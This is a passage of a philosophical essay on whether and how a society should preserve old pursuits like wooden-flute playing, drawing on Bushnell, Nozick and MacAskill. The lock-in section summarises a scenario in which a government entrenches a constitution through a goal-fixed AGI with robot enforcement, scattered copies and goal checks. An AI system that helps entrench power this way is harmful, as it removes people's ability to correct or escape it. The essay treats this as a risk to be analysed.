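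Kymlicka would let the people whose culture the flute belongs to decide whether to keep it, and Waldron would value it as one cultural material among many, so neither philosopher guarantees that it will be kept.

Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, argues that a society can't serve everyone by keeping whatever people enjoy now instead of choosing between pursuits, because people value practices that conflict. Michael Oakeshott, a British philosopher who defended the enjoyment of what is present and familiar, had compared society's rules to tools that a craftsman would be foolish to keep changing. Bushnell points out that only the craftsman uses his tools, while many people use the same rules for different projects. In a harbour shared by dinghy sailors and water-skiers, a low speed limit helps the sailors but spoils the water-skiing, so telling both groups to cherish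 what exists won't settle what the limit should be.

It may be unclear what the status quo is. In an example Bushnell borrows, a government could keep the same tariff, the prices that result from it, or the institutions that set it. Similarly, keeping the harbour as it is could mean preserving its speed limit, its quiet water, or its council's right to decide. If the number of motorboats triples, the speed limit will no longer keep the water quiet.

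Conflicts are milder when one side cares a lot and the other hardly at all. Bushnell cites the essayist Nassim Taleb's observation that most drinks sold in the United States are kosher, although observant Jews are a small part of the market, because it matters a great deal to them and nobody else minds. Taleb adds that this could change if kosher rules made drinks ten times as expensive. Flute players can likewise keep a pursuit they care about without others minding, as long as flutes are cheap and the playing doesn't keep the neighbours awake.

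Bushnell proposes that conservatives defend order, by which he means institutions that fit together and preserve what a society has learned from experience. This gives them something to offer people who don't share their habits. Conservatives would still have to show that a particular practice reflects wisdom and not just repetition, since practices like cat burning also lasted for centuries.

### How one choice could become permanent

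Mistakes about what to keep matter less if later generations can correct them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how that ability might end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do roughly any mental work a person can. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome before then, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards.

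In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI whose goal is to uphold that constitution.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, such as police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
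4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Values could also be locked in without a constitution. Rulers who never die could keep imposing their values. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a party or a faith. Parents and governments might choose what the next generation will want. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's remark that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that morality may advance the same way. If so, designing our successors would remove one source of moral progress.

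The usual causes of upheaval might also fade. Inventions would stop disrupting society once people had made all the important ones, and a single world power would have no rivals. If star systems proved much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled them first could keep them.

A government could achieve all this in stages. If it were secure for ten years, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. With a constant 10% risk in each period, its chance of surviving fifty periods is about 0.5%. If the risk starts at 10% but halves every period, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%.

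It is unclear whether the risk would fall like that. MacAskill says he isn't confident that such events will happen, only that they are reasonably likely in our lifetimes. He can point to many people who have tried to bring them about. Pope Innocent III's crusade helped to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. But Mary I burned Protestants to keep England Catholic, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. MacAskill answers that centuries of reversals don't rule out a lasting outcome, since a roulette wheel also spins unpredictably until the ball settles. That is a fair warning against relying on the past, but it doesn't show that a lasting outcome is getting closer.

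In the flute player's case, lock-in is dangerous whichever group wins control. If people who love present pursuits win, they might design every child to enjoy wooden flutes and small boats, and nobody would ever come to prefer something the rulers had not thought of. If people who care only about producing pleasure efficiently win, they might close the workshops, use every galaxy to produce pleasure more efficiently, and design successors who couldn't enjoy a flute. In either case there might be no dissidents. MacAskill expects the citizens of such a dictatorship to approve of it because their rulers would have designed them to.

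### What to do for people with new tastes

A society that wants to protect old pursuits can try to stop people's preferences from changing, keep the pursuits available, or preserve the means to revive them. These policies treat people with new tastes very differently.

| Policy | Someone whose tastes are new | Someone who later wants the flute |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the preferences | Never exists, or has to be changed back | Has it, but could not have wanted anything else |
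| Keep the option open | Can follow her own pursuit, but helps to pay for the flute and may find its place taken | Can start this week |
| Keep records, tools and skilled holders | Gets nearly all the room and pays very little | Has to wait while the holders train more teachers and makers |

Locking in people's preferences is the most effective way to protect flute playing, but it is also the worst for people. It also defeats one of the reasons for having options, which is that nobody knows what people will later want.

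Keeping a pursuit open to people means keeping it in practice, with players, makers, teachers and companions. This takes few resources for the flute, but preserving a pursuit that needs a coastline or a whole village can crowd out newer pursuits. For example, a town that reserves its harbour for sailing is also deciding that people can't water-ski there.

Keeping the means to revive a pursuit takes far fewer resources, but it works only if skilled people go on practising, since revivals have gone best where someone could still teach. Japan has long done this. Carpenters rebuild the main shrine buildings at Ise every twenty years, most recently in 2013, so each generation learns by doing the work. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for over a century, but it later resumed. Since the 1950s the government has also paid annual grants to masters of particular crafts and performing arts, popularly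 called Living National Treasures, partly so that they train successors.

A simple model can roughly estimate how many holders a craft needs. Suppose each holder has a 50% chance of failing to train a successor, these failures are independent, and after each generation the survivors teach enough people to restore the original number.

| Holders in each generation | Chance of losing the craft in one generation | Chance of losing it within ten generations |
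|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

Ten people scattered over the world could keep a craft going for centuries with almost no burden on anyone else. The model overestimates their chances, because a war or a collapse in funding would affect several of them at once. It also doesn't account for whether ten people are enough to keep all of a pursuit's skills in use. Ten flute makers could be enough, but ten speakers of a language would soon lose some skills, such as how to argue with a stranger in it.

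The records would also be useless to people whom an earlier generation had designed not to enjoy handmade music.

### Many communities and a way out

The three policies still leave somebody in charge of the list. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tried to do without such a person. He named very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, so he proposed a framework for utopia instead of a single utopia. People could found whatever communities they liked, and anyone could move to any other community that would accept them.

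He began with a thought experiment in which each person can create a world by imagining it, and so can everyone in that world. Nobody will stay in a world if she can imagine a better one that others would also stay in. So the worlds that last are those that no member would rather leave. Real people can't imagine others into existence, so the nearest practical equivalent is a great variety of communities competing for members. A community can have any internal rules, however strict, such as a ban on engines or flutes, as long as people are free to leave.

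This approach works better for new tastes than any list does, because someone with an odd new pursuit doesn't need permission, just a few companions. Finding them should be easier in a very large society. If one person in a million loves wooden flutes, a civilisation of 100 billion people has 100,000 flute lovers.

Nozick admitted that children are a difficulty. A child doesn't choose where she is born, and she can't use the right to leave unless she knows what else exists, which some parents don't want her to learn. American courts have faced this problem with the Amish, who farm with horses and still use many manual skills. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because the Court had considered the parents' wishes but not those of most of the children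 involved. Most young Amish people join the church as adults, but their choice is harder to interpret because leaving means starting again with only eight years of schooling.

Pursuits that need many participants raise another problem. Suppose ten people dance together every week, and the dance needs eight. Three of them leave for something they each value 1 point more than the dance. The other seven lose the dance, which was worth 5 points to each. Although everyone was free to leave, the ten are worse off by 32 points in total.

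Nozick could answer that the seven should offer one of the three something to stay. They need only one, who would accept slightly more than 1 point, and the dance is worth 35 points to the seven altogether. Many clubs do something like this when they waive a fee or let a good tenor choose the songs. But a dancer who knows her partner is there for the money loses some of what she came for. A language or a village festival may also involve too many people for anyone to arrange such a deal.

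The framework also needs a power strong enough to stop any community from imprisoning its members, and that power could abuse its strength. Nozick's libertarian minimal state would have to avoid doing so for a very long time. Making the state permanent to be safe would also be a lock-in, though one that left people more choice than most.

### A place to choose from

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a way to aim at a good future without choosing one now. He uses "viatopia" to mean a stage at which a society is already heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares our position to that of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that an education will keep her options open.

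MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with what the writer Kevin Kelly called protopianism, which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. Generations of utopians have confidently designed societies that their descendants found horrible. In an earlier post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill said that the harm some 20th-century utopian movements did should make people wary of any narrow ideal. He thinks protopianism is better but not enough for the arrival of AI far more capable than people, when many huge problems would come at once and somebody would have to rank them.

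His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He adds conditions for steering well, such as people able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and a wide variety of futures that remain possible.

A society that means to reflect on its values has a reason to keep some practices going while it does so. If it let every present craft lapse, it could still have many futures open to it, but it would have trouble judging some of them. People who have never lived with handmade music, for example, can't easily say what a future without it would lack. The same reason applies to unfamiliar pursuits as well as old ones, and it might no longer hold once the reflection is over.

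The definition is hard to apply because nobody can check whether a society is on track for a destination that nobody can describe. MacAskill tries to get round this by listing things that would help on almost any route, though he says the list is meant to illustrate the idea, not to define it. He promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice, but Forethought's *William MacAskill* page showed no further article with "viatopia" in its title by late April 2026. In the interview recorded that February, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he warned that making today's best guesses permanent could build in errors nobody can yet see.

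MacAskill has also suggested some practical steps, including preventing dictatorships backed by AGI, delaying the large-scale use of resources in space, and making more commitments that are explicitly temporary, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026). A reserve for old pursuits could be one such temporary commitment. Its charter might lapse after fifty years unless the people then alive renewed it, so a generation with new tastes could take the land back and keep only the records and a few teachers.

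The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopia's structures, which is in tension with the temporary commitments. If every rule expires, so do the rules that protect free debate and the right to leave, and whoever is in power then may not want to renew them.
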